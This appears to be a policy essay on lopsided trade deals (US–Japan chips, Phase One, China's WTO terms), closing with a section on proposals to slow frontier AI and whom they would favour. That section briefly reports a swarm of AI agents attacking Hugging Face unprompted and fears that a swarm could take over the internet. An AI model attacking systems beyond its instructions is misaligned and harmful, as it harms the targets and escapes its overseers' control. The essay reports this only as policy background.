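According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Absurd "20% Share Problem"*, the Americans justified the 20 per cent target by arguing that Japanese companies had 20 per cent of the American market and that Americans should have as much of Japan's. But by Irwin's figures, Japan's share of American chip consumption was 12.3 per cent in 1984 and 9.8 per cent in 1986, so the target would have given foreign companies about twice the share in Japan that Japanese companies had in the United States.

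Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had no legal power to make companies raise their prices or buy foreign chips. It told them to cut output and asked about their purchasing plans, but many did not comply at first. On 27 March 1987 President Reagan announced 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese goods. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) calls this the first and largest such retaliation against Japan since the war. Some reports said that MITI was secretly pleased, because the penalty showed Japanese companies that they should follow its instructions. A government that signs an AI agreement could face the same difficulty if it makes promises about private laboratories' behaviour that it has no power to enforce.

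The two countries disagreed about the size of the foreign share. As the agreement neared its end in 1991, the American industry put it at 13.1 per cent and Japan at 17.9, according to Tech Monitor, so they could also disagree about how far Japan was from the target. The renewed agreement of 1991 gave Japan until the end of 1992 to reach the target, which it described as "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". The foreign share reached 20.2 per cent in the last quarter of 1992, which surprised almost everyone. Irwin credits this mainly to pressure from MITI and to American companies' greater presence in Japan. The threat of more tariffs presumably helped MITI to apply that pressure.

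### Who gained from the chip agreement

Japanese chipmakers had felt abandoned when MITI accepted the American terms, but the agreement soon made many of them richer. When they cut output to satisfy the price rules, world prices rose, and they reportedly made $1.2 billion in 1988 on one type of DRAM. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) concludes that the minimum prices harmed American industry more than Japanese industry. The rules protected profits on memory chips, and Japanese companies made about 90 per cent of those chips. The minimum prices also did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy chips more cheaply than their American rivals.

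IBM, Hewlett-Packard and other American computer makers campaigned against the price rules, and the 1991 agreement dropped them, keeping only the clause on market share. Japan had stopped monitoring prices in other countries in 1988, after the European Community won a case under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the world trade rules of the time. The United States had enough leverage to get the terms it asked for, but some of those terms hurt American companies.

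Japan's share of world chip sales fell from about half in 1988 to about a tenth three decades later. The 1986 agreement may have contributed unintentionally, because it did not cover South Korean producers, and high prices helped them enter the memory business sooner. But they might well have entered anyway. American companies had meanwhile moved into microprocessors and custom chips, and Irwin considers this shift a better explanation of the American recovery than the agreement.

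### The Plaza Accord and Japan's slowdown

Chinese commentators often cite the chip agreement and the Plaza Accord as proof that Washington cripples any country that comes close to overtaking it. In the accord, reached at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 22 September 1985, the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain agreed to lower the value of the dollar. A dollar bought about 240 yen just before the meeting and about 155 a year later, which made Japanese exports much more expensive for Americans. In the Chinese account, Japan then cut interest rates to protect its economy, cheap credit fed a bubble in shares and land, and the bubble's collapse after 1989 ended Japan's rise. Beijing concluded that it should not let the yuan rise quickly under American pressure.

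Parts of this story are true. Japan's central bank cut its main interest rate from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent between January 1986 and February 1987, partly because of the strong yen. The United States was also pressing Japan to spend more at home, so American pressure contributed to both the cheap credit and the strong yen.

The accord is hard to blame for everything that followed, because Japan's economy was booming again by 1988 and the long slowdown came in the 1990s. West Germany signed the same accord and its currency also rose steeply, but it had no comparable bubble. The International Monetary Fund concluded in its *World Economic Outlook* of April 2011 that the accord did not make Japan's lost decades inevitable. It blamed the scale of the stimulus and the weaknesses that the bubble's collapse exposed. Economists who study the 1990s mostly look for causes inside Japan. In *The 1990s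 in Japan*, Fumio Hayashi and Edward Prescott (2002) emphasised slower productivity growth and a shorter working week. In *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap (2008) found that banks had kept failing companies alive with cheap loans, which held back healthier ones.

Japan's own decisions therefore seem to have mattered more than American pressure. Beijing can still reasonably draw a narrower lesson from the 1980s, that a country needs something of its own to withhold if it wants better terms. Japan depended on the United States for its defence as well as its exports, and could hardly risk losing either.

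### What China accepted in 2020

Trump's first trade war began in July 2018 with a tariff of 25 per cent on $34 billion of Chinese goods. China retaliated, and by the following May the United States was charging 25 per cent on goods worth about $250 billion a year. That month China's chief negotiator, Liu He, told Chinese reporters that a deal would have to remove all the new US tariffs, set a realistic level for the purchases the United States was asking China to make, and have a text balanced enough to respect both countries' dignity.

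The Phase One agreement, signed on 15 January 2020, met none of his conditions in full. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at the 2017 rate (clause quoted by the law firm Nixon Peabody, 2020). The United States made no matching promise to buy from China. According to the trade law blog Regulating for Globalization, the 36 provisions on intellectual property "predominantly target China". The text also contained no American tariff cuts, and most of the tariffs stayed, as Covington expected in *U.S.-China "Phase One" Trade Deal* (2020).

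Washington did offer some tariff relief unilaterally. According to the US Trade Representative's notice *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025), it cancelled a round of tariffs due in December 2019 and halved another set from 15 per cent to 7.5 per cent in February 2020. The 25 per cent tariffs remained. Because the relief was not part of the agreement, a later president could reverse it without breaking the agreement.

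China was probably better off than it would have been with no deal, since the alternative was more tariffs. So although the 2020 agreement was lopsided, it was not a tool of the stronger party in the more serious sense of leaving the weaker one worse off. But it did nothing to stop the United States from restricting chip exports to China in October 2022 or raising tariffs on Chinese electric cars in 2024.

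### A dispute clause without a judge

The United States and China agreed to settle disputes over their 2020 trade deal themselves, without the neutral panel that trade agreements usually provide. *The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter* (2020) sets out the procedure. A government with a complaint sends it to an office of the other government. If officials cannot settle it, the complaint goes to deputy ministers and then to the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice-premier. If they fail too, the complaining government may suspend some of its own obligations or take another measure, such as a tariff, "in a proportionate way that it considers appropriate".

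The accused government must then accept the penalty without retaliating if it thinks the other side acted in good faith. If it doesn't, its remedy is to leave the whole agreement. For example, if Washington put a tariff on $1 billion of Chinese furniture, Beijing would break the rules by responding with a tariff on $1 billion of American pork. It would have to either absorb the loss or end a deal that covered hundreds of billions of dollars in trade.

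These rules applied equally to both governments, but China had made most of the promises, so it had few American ones to enforce. Chinese state media nonetheless presented the procedure as a success. Zheng (2020), in *The importance of dispute resolution in China-U.S. phase one deal*, a commentary for the broadcaster CGTN, said the procedure was about preventing another trade war. *The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter* was more doubtful, predicting that the Trump administration would impose tariffs whenever it was unhappy, with or without the clause, and that China had no more reason to accept them than before. This seems the better prediction, given what happened five years later.

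### What China bought

Chad Bown's *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (2022) found that China bought $288.8 billion of American exports in 2020 and 2021, or 57 per cent of the $502.4 billion it had committed to buy, which included the extra $200 billion. Its purchases were $13.6 billion less than two years of buying at the 2017 rate.

| Exports | Share of the 2017 total | Share of the commitment bought | Main difficulties |
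|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | 44% | 59% | Carmakers had left; Boeing's 737 MAX was grounded |
| Services | 37% | 52% | The pandemic stopped most travel |
| Farm goods | 14% | 83% | Soya bean sales fell over 30% short of their target |
| Energy | About 5% | 37% | American companies lacked capacity |

The pandemic explains the shortfall in services well, because tourism and business travel, which had made up more than half of American services exports to China, fell by 90 per cent in 2020. It explains the shortfall in manufacturing less well, because Tesla and BMW had moved production for Chinese buyers out of the United States in 2018 in response to the tariffs, and Boeing's sales had collapsed in 2019 after two crashes. China's total goods imports grew by 31 per cent in 2021, yet by Bown's figures it bought only about 56 per cent of what it had promised for that year, down from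 59 per cent in 2020.

China could not meet some of the targets by itself. American energy companies had reportedly told the administration in January 2020 that they could not produce enough to fill the orders. Bown sees some bad faith on both sides, because they signed terms that were unrealistic from the start. Although the United States, as the stronger market, obtained a large promise, Bown estimates that its exports to China in 2018–21 were about 19 per cent lower than they would have been without the trade war and the deal.

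The US government did little about the missed target for almost four years. On 24 October 2025, six days before Trump was due to meet Xi in South Korea, it opened an investigation into China's compliance. In its notice, the USTR put the shortfall at more than $217 billion out of more than $535 billion, so China had bought about 59 per cent of the target. The USTR also accused China of breaking its promises on intellectual property and market access. The law firm Baker Botts (2025) noted that the announcement did not mention the deal's own dispute procedure. The administration instead used Section 301, as the Reagan administration had against Japan.

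China's Commerce Ministry replied in February 2026 that it had met its obligations despite the pandemic, and that American export controls had violated the spirit of the deal, according to Xinhua's *China hopes U.S. will view implementation of phase-one trade deal objectively, rationally*. Its claim to have fully delivered on trade is inconsistent with both counts of the purchases. Its complaint about export controls is stronger, because Washington was asking China to buy more while refusing to sell it some of the technology it most wanted. There was no neutral panel to weigh the two arguments, so Washington could keep the missed target as leverage for years and use it when it chose.

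### Rare earths and the truce

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods again, citing China's role in the supply of fentanyl. China responded with its own tariffs and then limited exports of rare earths. According to Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended* (2026), tariffs were heading towards 150 per cent before both sides paused. On 9 October 2025, China announced much broader export controls.

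Three weeks later, in South Korea, Trump and Xi agreed on a truce. China suspended its October controls for a year. Trump cut the fentanyl tariff from 20 per cent to 10, and the United States suspended for a year a new rule extending its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Suspending that rule is the best evidence of how much leverage rare earths gave Beijing, because American officials had usually insisted that export controls were a national security matter and not open to bargaining.

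American leverage shrank in February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs, removing the tariffs he had put on China in his second term. According to The Straits Times' *China warns US it will respond if trade probe spurs new tariffs* (2026), Trade Representative Jamieson Greer answered that the administration could still impose duties under Section 301. The Phase One investigation was one way to do that, and Beijing warned that it would take "all necessary measures" in response.

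Before the September summit in Washington, the two governments extended the truce by two months, from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир'я до 2027 року* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg, says that Washington had considered three to six months and that Beijing had wanted a longer period of stability. Washington also complained that China was $17 billion behind on agreed purchases of farm goods, a smaller version of the earlier dispute over Phase One. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, a former adviser to China's Foreign Ministry, was not worried by the short extension. He said the Americans could not end their dependence on Chinese rare earths in two months and would have to come back and ask for more.

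### More even terms and shorter promises

The new Board of Trade, which the two governments agreed to create after the May summit, is more balanced than Phase One. It is meant to arrange tariff cuts on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction, whereas the main promise of 2020 was for China to buy more from the United States. The board first met by video on 13 November 2026, and a working group on agriculture is to discuss access to both countries' markets. But China has still promised to buy American soya beans and coal, so the relationship is still not fully reciprocal. That autumn, Law360's *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension* reported that the United States would also keep its tariffs from Trump's first term on about $50 billion of Chinese goods.

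China's ability to retaliate is the most plausible reason it got better terms. In 2020 it faced the same American president and many of the same demands, and made most of the promises. The Supreme Court's ruling also helped China, and Trump's wish for good news before the midterm elections may have too. But the truce came before both, when the main change since 2020 was China's control of rare earths.

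Japan's chip agreement lasted five years, and both sides renewed it. The US–China arrangement has been less stable. The main American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 stayed in place for years after Phase One. Since 2025 the two governments have worked from one deadline to the next, and not all the deadlines coincide. China's suspension of its curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and other manufacturers need, now runs to 27 January 2027, according to Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026). Mint also cites research which found that American companies hit by tariffs in the earlier trade war took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier. A company cannot plan around a two-month extension, so it has reason to keep looking for suppliers elsewhere even while the truce holds.

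Each government has a similar reason to reduce its dependence on the other, and that reason grows stronger whenever either uses its leverage. When rare-earth shipments from China to Japan stopped during a dispute over islands in 2010, Japan began to invest in other sources. Over the next decade it cut the Chinese share of its supply from roughly 90 per cent to 60. This slow pace suggests that China will keep much of its leverage for several more years. The United States may prefer short extensions because it expects to need Chinese minerals less later, while China expects to need American chips less.

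Short deals also have an advantage, since Fearon's argument about bargaining suggests that governments will hold out less over terms that last only two months. A permanent agreement on chips and minerals might have taken years to negotiate, and tariffs could have risen again in the meantime. The Board of Trade does not attempt such an agreement, and its equal cuts cover only non-sensitive goods, which presumably leaves out the chips and rare earths that give each side power over the other.

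## China's entry into the World Trade Organization

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets rules for international trade and settles disputes about them, on 11 December 2001. To join, it accepted harsher terms than existing members had, and Chinese critics complained that the terms favoured foreigners. By 2018 the US government had decided that the bargain favoured China. The WTO had judges, unlike the 2020 trade deal, and China won cases against the United States. The United States later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and since December 2019 a losing country has been able to stop a ruling from taking effect.

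### Fifteen years at the door

China asked in July 1986 to resume its place in GATT, the WTO's predecessor. A working party began to examine the request in March 1987, and China applied to join the new WTO in December 1995, according to the working party's report. Zhu Rongji, the Chinese premier, said in 1999 that the talks had gone on long enough to turn the negotiators' black hair white.

Washington had strong leverage in these talks. Chinese exports to the United States already faced the same low tariffs as those of most countries, but only because the president renewed this treatment every year, and Congress could vote to block the renewal. Without renewal, the average American tariff on Chinese goods would have risen from about 4 per cent to more than 30. Joining the WTO would persuade Congress to make the low tariffs permanent.

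Chinese negotiators asked for the lighter obligations that developing countries receive. Other members objected that China exported too much to qualify for all of them. The two sides compromised on farm subsidies. Rich countries could spend up to 5 per cent of the value of production on the subsidies that distort trade most, and developing countries could spend up to 10 per cent. China accepted a limit of 8.5 per cent, which was closer to the one for developing countries.

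China cut its average tariff from 15.3 per cent in 2001 to 9.8 per cent by 2010, according to a 2018 Chinese government white paper. Its tariff on cars fell from 80 per cent or more to 25 per cent. The United States did not have to lower its ordinary tariffs. President Bill Clinton, asking Congress to support the deal in March 2000, called it "the equivalent of a one-way street". This was a fair description of the tariffs, although the United States would also have to lift its textile quotas.

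Many Chinese officials agreed with Clinton that the terms favoured the United States. Premier Zhu Rongji took a large package of concessions to Washington in April 1999. Clinton turned it down, and American officials then published the terms, which some Chinese ministries had not seen. Joseph Fewsmith's *China and the WTO* (1999) reports that critics in China compared them to the Twenty-One Demands that Japan made of China in 1915. The ministries that ran telecommunications and farming feared foreign competition. In May, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which made any concession to Washington harder to defend. The two governments still reached an agreement that November.

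Zhu thought competition would do China good. He wanted to reform state-owned companies, and a treaty would make it harder for their protectors to resist, because anyone who wanted to keep a tariff would be asking China to break its word. The leadership also wanted to end the annual American vote and to have a say in future trade rules. It seems to have decided that staying out would be worse than accepting the special terms, whether or not it considered them fair.

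The fear that imports would ruin Chinese industry proved mostly wrong. China's total exports grew about sevenfold between 2001 and 2011. Its annual vehicle production rose from about 2.3 million to 18.4 million over the same period, helped by a rule that foreign carmakers had to work with a Chinese partner. Soya bean farmers did worse, as soya bean imports nearly quadrupled.

### The special terms

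The WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001) contains the protocol that set the conditions for China's entry. Many of these conditions applied only to China or went further than the usual WTO rules.

| Section | What it provided | End date | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | China gives up most export taxes | None | China lost a case over rare earths |
| 15 | Others may disregard Chinese prices when they judge dumping | December 2016 for the main provision | The United States still disregards them |
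| 16 | Others may restrict sudden increases in Chinese imports | December 2013 | Washington used it once, on tyres |
| 18 | WTO bodies review China's compliance every year | Eight annual reviews and a final one by year 10 | No penalties followed |

Section 15 had the largest effect. Officials usually test for dumping by comparing an exporter's price abroad with its price at home. If a Chinese factory sells a chair for $50 in both China and the United States, it is not dumping by this test. Section 15 let American officials ignore the Chinese price unless the producers could clearly show that their industry worked on market terms. If officials estimated from costs in a third country that the chair should sell for $70, they could add a duty of $20, or 40 per cent.

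China's accession protocol let importing countries disregard Chinese prices and costs in anti-dumping cases when producers could not show that they operated under market conditions. This permission was to "expire 15 years after the date of accession", but the United States and the European Union kept using other methods after that date passed in December 2016. China complained to the WTO about both. China suspended the European case in 2019, reportedly after a draft ruling went against it.

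*Interpreting Paragraph 15 of China's Protocol of Accession* correctly argues that the text never promised China automatic recognition as a market economy. But the protocol also contains no promise that importing countries may keep disregarding Chinese prices after 15 years, and if they could do so anyway, it is hard to see why the negotiators included a deadline. China's grievance seems justified, because it accepted unequal treatment for those 15 years and then found that the other side read the end date differently.

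Section 16 was harsh on paper. An ordinary safeguard, or temporary limit on a surge of imports, requires proof of serious injury to domestic producers and normally applies to every exporting country. Section 16 required only "material injury", a lower standard, and allowed a government to restrict Chinese goods alone. Another country could then add its own limits if it feared that the goods would be diverted to it. China could not retaliate for two years if its exports had grown only as a share of the market, or for three years if they had grown in absolute terms.

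President George W. Bush rejected every request that reached him to limit Chinese imports under Section 16. Barack Obama approved one in 2009 and put a tariff on Chinese tyres for three years, starting at 35 per cent. China challenged the tariff at the WTO and lost, according to the USCC's *WTO Cases Brought by China against the United States* (2016), a list by a commission that advises Congress. The power to impose Section 16 safeguards ended on schedule, perhaps because its 12-year limit was unambiguous.

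The yearly reviews required little of China beyond supplying information in advance. The WTO could make recommendations, and China could use the meetings to complain about import restrictions that other members had kept against it.

The ban on export taxes attracted less notice in 2001 but mattered more later. In 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan complained about Chinese taxes and quotas on rare earth exports. China said these restrictions protected the environment. WTO judges ruled in 2014 that the environmental exceptions in the general trade rules could not excuse a breach of the export tax ban in China's own protocol. China removed the quotas and taxes in 2015. The harsher terms were therefore enforceable, and China obeyed a ruling that reduced its leverage. It regained that leverage a decade later through export licences.

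### How China won a case over double duties

The United States can impose an anti-dumping duty on an import to offset an unfairly low price, and a countervailing duty to offset a foreign subsidy. The Commerce Department had long refused to use countervailing duties against non-market economies, reasoning that a subsidy means little where the state sets prices. Ahn (2016), in *International Decisions*, describes how the department suddenly reversed this policy after Canada imposed such duties on Chinese goods. It now treated China as enough of a market for officials to measure subsidies, though they still did not trust its prices.

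A countervailing duty and an anti-dumping duty can penalise the same subsidy twice if officials use a third country's costs to measure dumping. Suppose a tyre costs $100 to make, and a $20 subsidy lets a Chinese factory sell it for $80 at home and abroad. If officials used Chinese prices, they would find no dumping and add only a countervailing duty of $20. If they used a third country's costs, they would decide that the tyre should sell for $100 and add another $20 for dumping. An American importer would then pay $120 for a tyre that would have cost $100 without any subsidy. The overlap is smaller if the factory keeps part of the subsidy as profit, so officials have to investigate how far the subsidy lowered the price.

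China complained to the WTO on 19 September 2008 about US duties on steel pipe, off-road tyres and woven sacks. According to USTR's *Definitive Anti-Dumping and Countervailing Duties on Certain Products from China*, consultations between the two governments failed, and the WTO set up a panel in January 2009. In October 2010 the panel rejected most of China's main arguments, including the one about double duties.

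China appealed on five points, and in March 2011 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, reversed the panel on two of the most important. It held that the United States had broken the rules by failing to check whether it was penalising the same subsidy twice. It also narrowed the meaning of "public body", the term used to decide when cheap supplies from a state-owned company count as a subsidy. The company had to possess or exercise governmental authority, not just be owned by the government. The judges still accepted that China's state-owned banks met this test, and they let American officials use prices from outside China to measure subsidies.

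The two governments agreed that the United States would comply by February 2012, then moved the deadline to 25 April. The United States put its new calculations into effect on 21 August, almost four months late, and announced ten days later that it had complied in full. An earlier edition of *WTO Cases Brought by China against the United States* records that China disputed this in September. The process had taken nearly four years, and because WTO rulings apply only to the future, duties already paid were not refunded.

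China also had to bring repeated complaints to the WTO. According to the USCC, WTO judges faulted the United States over double duties in another case, and USTR still lists China's 2012 complaint about countervailing duties as pending. In a separate dispute over how Commerce calculated dumping, arbitrators decided in 2019 that China could impose penalties of up to about $3.6 billion a year on American trade. The United States was still reporting on its progress in that case in February 2026.

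These victories were slow and partial, but China probably could not have won them by bargaining. In 2008 it had no leverage comparable to its later control of rare earths, and the officials who decided its complaint did not work for the US government. Their rulings made the United States change some calculations that it had defended for years, though they did not make it treat China generously.

### Why Washington changed its mind

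American imports from China rose from $102 billion in 2001 to $399 billion in 2011. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compared local labour markets across the United States by how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. To separate the effect of Chinese supply from changes in American demand, they looked at which Chinese products were also selling more in other rich countries. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition. In *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that this competition led to total job losses of 2 to 2.4 million between 1999 and 2011.

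Those figures measure Chinese competition as a whole, much of which would have come without WTO membership. American tariffs on Chinese goods hardly changed when China joined. In *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (2016), Justin Pierce and Peter Schott isolated the effect of making the low tariffs permanent. Employment fell most in the industries where tariffs would have risen most if Congress had ended China's low-tariff status. They argue that companies had hesitated to move production to China while a single vote in Congress could ruin the investment.

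Americans also gained from cheaper goods and, to a lesser extent, from exports. Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro (2019) estimated in *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics* that Chinese competition eliminated about 550,000 manufacturing jobs but left the country as a whole slightly better off. A town whose furniture factory closed could still be worse off. The research provides much stronger evidence that China's entry hurt many American workers than that it made the United States poorer.

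In January 2018 the US Trade Representative told Congress that the United States had "erred in supporting China's entry into the WTO" on terms that had failed to produce an open market economy. This was a criticism of the terms more than of the decision to admit China. The Biden administration reached a similar verdict, saying that after 23 years of membership China still had a "state-directed, non-market approach" (USTR, 2025).

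Hong Xiaodong, head of the WTO department at China's Commerce Ministry, replied that the 2018 report judged China by American law instead of WTO rules. He added that it contradicted the 15 earlier reports, which had praised China's compliance. Yicai Global reported his statement in *Chinese Commerce Ministry Condemns US Report on China WTO Compliance*. He exaggerated the contrast, because the earlier reports also contained long lists of complaints. His point about the rules was stronger, because the WTO does not forbid a government to own companies or direct an economy. China has since made a similar accusation against the United States. A 2025 Chinese report urged Washington to drop its "reciprocal tariffs" and obey WTO rules, according to China Daily.

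China kept most of the promises that outsiders could easily check, such as its tariff cuts. It is harder to tell whether it kept others. Section 7 of the protocol forbids Chinese authorities from making foreign investment conditional on the transfer of technology, but American companies said that officials pressed them to hand over technology, often in private and without a written order. Companies that wanted to stay in China had little reason to give evidence, so this promise was difficult to enforce even with a court.

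Washington's strongest leverage was its power to keep China out of the WTO, which it lost when China joined in 2001. After that, any new rule on subsidies or state companies needed China's consent. Countries without nuclear weapons lost leverage in the same way when they made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. The United States could have asked for tougher terms in 1999, but Premier Zhu Rongji was already under attack for conceding too much and might not have been able to accept them.

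### How one member disabled the court

The Appellate Body had seven seats and needed three judges for each appeal. WTO members filled the seats by consensus, so any one member could block an appointment. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge in 2016, and the Trump administration then blocked every appointment. Trump's officials claimed that the rulings unfairly favoured developing countries such as China, according to Space War's *WTO chief urges US to avoid paralysing trade system* (2018). On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving only Zhao Hong, who was Chinese, and the Appellate Body could no longer hear new appeals.

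The claim of bias towards China is weak. Jeffrey Schott and Euijin Jung of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, counted 23 American complaints against China by early 2019 and found that the United States had not lost any of those already decided. The other American objection, that the judges created obligations governments had never accepted, has more substance. One of the examples American officials cite most often is the "public body" ruling of 2011, which China won.

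On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies. It was the 102nd such proposal, and the United States again refused, citing 56 occasions between 2000 and 2019 when it thought the judges had exceeded their powers. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) summarises the exchange.

Panels still hear cases, and members had brought 55 new ones since the appeals court stopped working, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). But a panel's ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can delay it indefinitely by appealing to a court with no judges. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, says such a case "goes into the void".

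China found this out when it challenged American tax credits for clean energy. That second case looked more promising than the one over double duties, because China won at the first stage.

| Step | Double duties | Clean energy tax credits |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | September 2008 | March 2024 |
| Panel's ruling | October 2010, mostly for the United States | January 2026, for China |
| Appeal | By China; judges ruled within four months | By the United States; no judges to hear it |
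| Ruling takes effect | March 2011 | Not while the appeal is waiting |
| American response | New calculations in August 2012 | None required |

The panel found that the tax credits discriminated against imports and included prohibited subsidies. It rejected the American defence that the credits protected public morals, which Washington said included norms of fair competition. USTR (2026) replied that the ruling ignored the harm done by China's own industrial policies. When the United States appealed on 24 February, the chair of the WTO's dispute body took the ruling off that day's agenda. China said it was disappointed that Washington had appealed to a court that did not function, according to SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026), a Shanghai university's copy of the WTO's summary. China's practical loss may be small, because Congress voted in 2025 to end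 some of the credits early.

China has also appealed a ruling when there were no judges to hear the appeal, though the United States alone had blocked the appointment of new ones. In August 2023 a WTO panel ruled against the tariffs China had imposed in response to American duties on steel and aluminium, and China appealed the following month. Both governments have accepted neutral judgment more readily when they expected to win.

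Washington left the ABM Treaty openly, after giving notice, which also released Russia from the treaty's limits. It did not need to leave the WTO, because it made rulings against itself easy to block while keeping its right as a member to bring complaints against China. The rules for appointing judges or inspectors may therefore matter as much as an exit clause in determining how a strong country can escape an agreement, especially if each side can veto the appointments.

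China, Brazil, the European Union and other members set up a substitute for the WTO's appeals court in 2020, in which arbitrators hear appeals between the countries that join. It has bound China too. In 2025, arbitrators ruled partly for the European Union in a patent dispute with China. The United States has not joined, so China cannot use the arrangement for complaints against Washington. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have no other members to keep a tribunal running if either country stopped cooperating.

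In October 2026, members discussed another remedy, making panel rulings final so that losing governments could no longer block them by appealing. But the change would probably need American consent.

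## Proposals to slow frontier AI and whom they would favour

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged AI companies to slow down and Washington to tighten its chip controls against China. Other writers have proposed using threats to bring China into a joint slowdown, or a treaty banning large training runs in both countries. Neither government has adopted any of these plans. Which side a slowdown would favour depends largely on how much Chinese developers rely on American progress and on what happens to the chip controls.

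### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier models while continuing to train them. Amodei argued for this because companies were increasingly using AI to build the next generation of AI, which made progress much faster, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI model host Hugging Face without being told to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

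The plan has three steps, which need not follow in strict order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Anthropic committed only to the first step.

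Amodei also limited the slowdown to the lead that companies in democracies hold over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). If the lead is seven months, they have seven months to work on safety, and no more unless China slows down too. Amodei therefore wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and the renting of chips in other countries. He also wanted policymakers to stop unauthorised distillation.

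Under this plan, American companies would give up speed, and China would lose imported chips and an easy way to learn from American models. The order of the steps favours the United States, because Washington could tighten its controls at once, while China would not learn what it would get for cooperating until the third step. Evaluators working inside American companies might detect cheating. China would have no pacing promise to break until it joined, though its companies could keep smuggling chips.

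On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei restated the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the American law he outlined. Under it, for an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work. Regulators would block models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also backed the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which would tighten controls on chips.

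A capability threshold stops the leader first. If American models reached it in January and Chinese ones trailed by seven months, China could keep advancing until August and catch up. If only American law imposed the threshold, China could then pass it. A joint agreement would require China to stop there too, so the threshold would work like an equal ceiling, which holds back the stronger party most. The kind of limit Amodei prefers could therefore suit China better than his talk of a large lead suggests, provided both countries accepted it.

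Bauschard objects that Amodei never says what kind of AI lead he means. The United States might have the better model for mathematics while China runs AI in more factories, hospitals and drones. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead might tempt Beijing to move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent. This is speculation about Chinese thinking, but Amodei argues that a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily, and Chinese officials can apply the same reasoning to an American lead.

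### Two opposite accusations

Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered Amodei two days after the essay appeared, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. The state-run Global Times had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports both replies.

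China Daily, another state newspaper, accused Amodei and the American executives who supported him of working together to hinder China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors interested. "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," it wrote, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. This criticism is fair to Amodei's first two steps, which leave China out, but it overlooks his third. China Daily also said the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone.

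Some Chinese commentators doubted that anyone would slow down. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that the companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), which carried his remarks, also quotes the trade researcher Li Yong, who called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies that had invested hugely without gaining an overwhelming edge. Anthropic later postponed a training run, which is slight evidence against Ma's prediction, but the delay is only six weeks and the company describes it as an experiment.

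Trump called the campaign for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could allow China to overtake the United States. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge. Amodei shared their aim of staying ahead of China but disagreed with them about how to do it.

Trump and the Chinese newspapers were describing different slowdowns. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* notes that American laboratories would handicap themselves by slowing down alone, whereas a slowdown that also bound China would freeze the race while the Americans are ahead. It predicts that China will refuse, because China is closing the gap in models and adding electricity capacity much faster than the United States. Beijing also rejects limits on its nuclear arsenal while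 it is behind.

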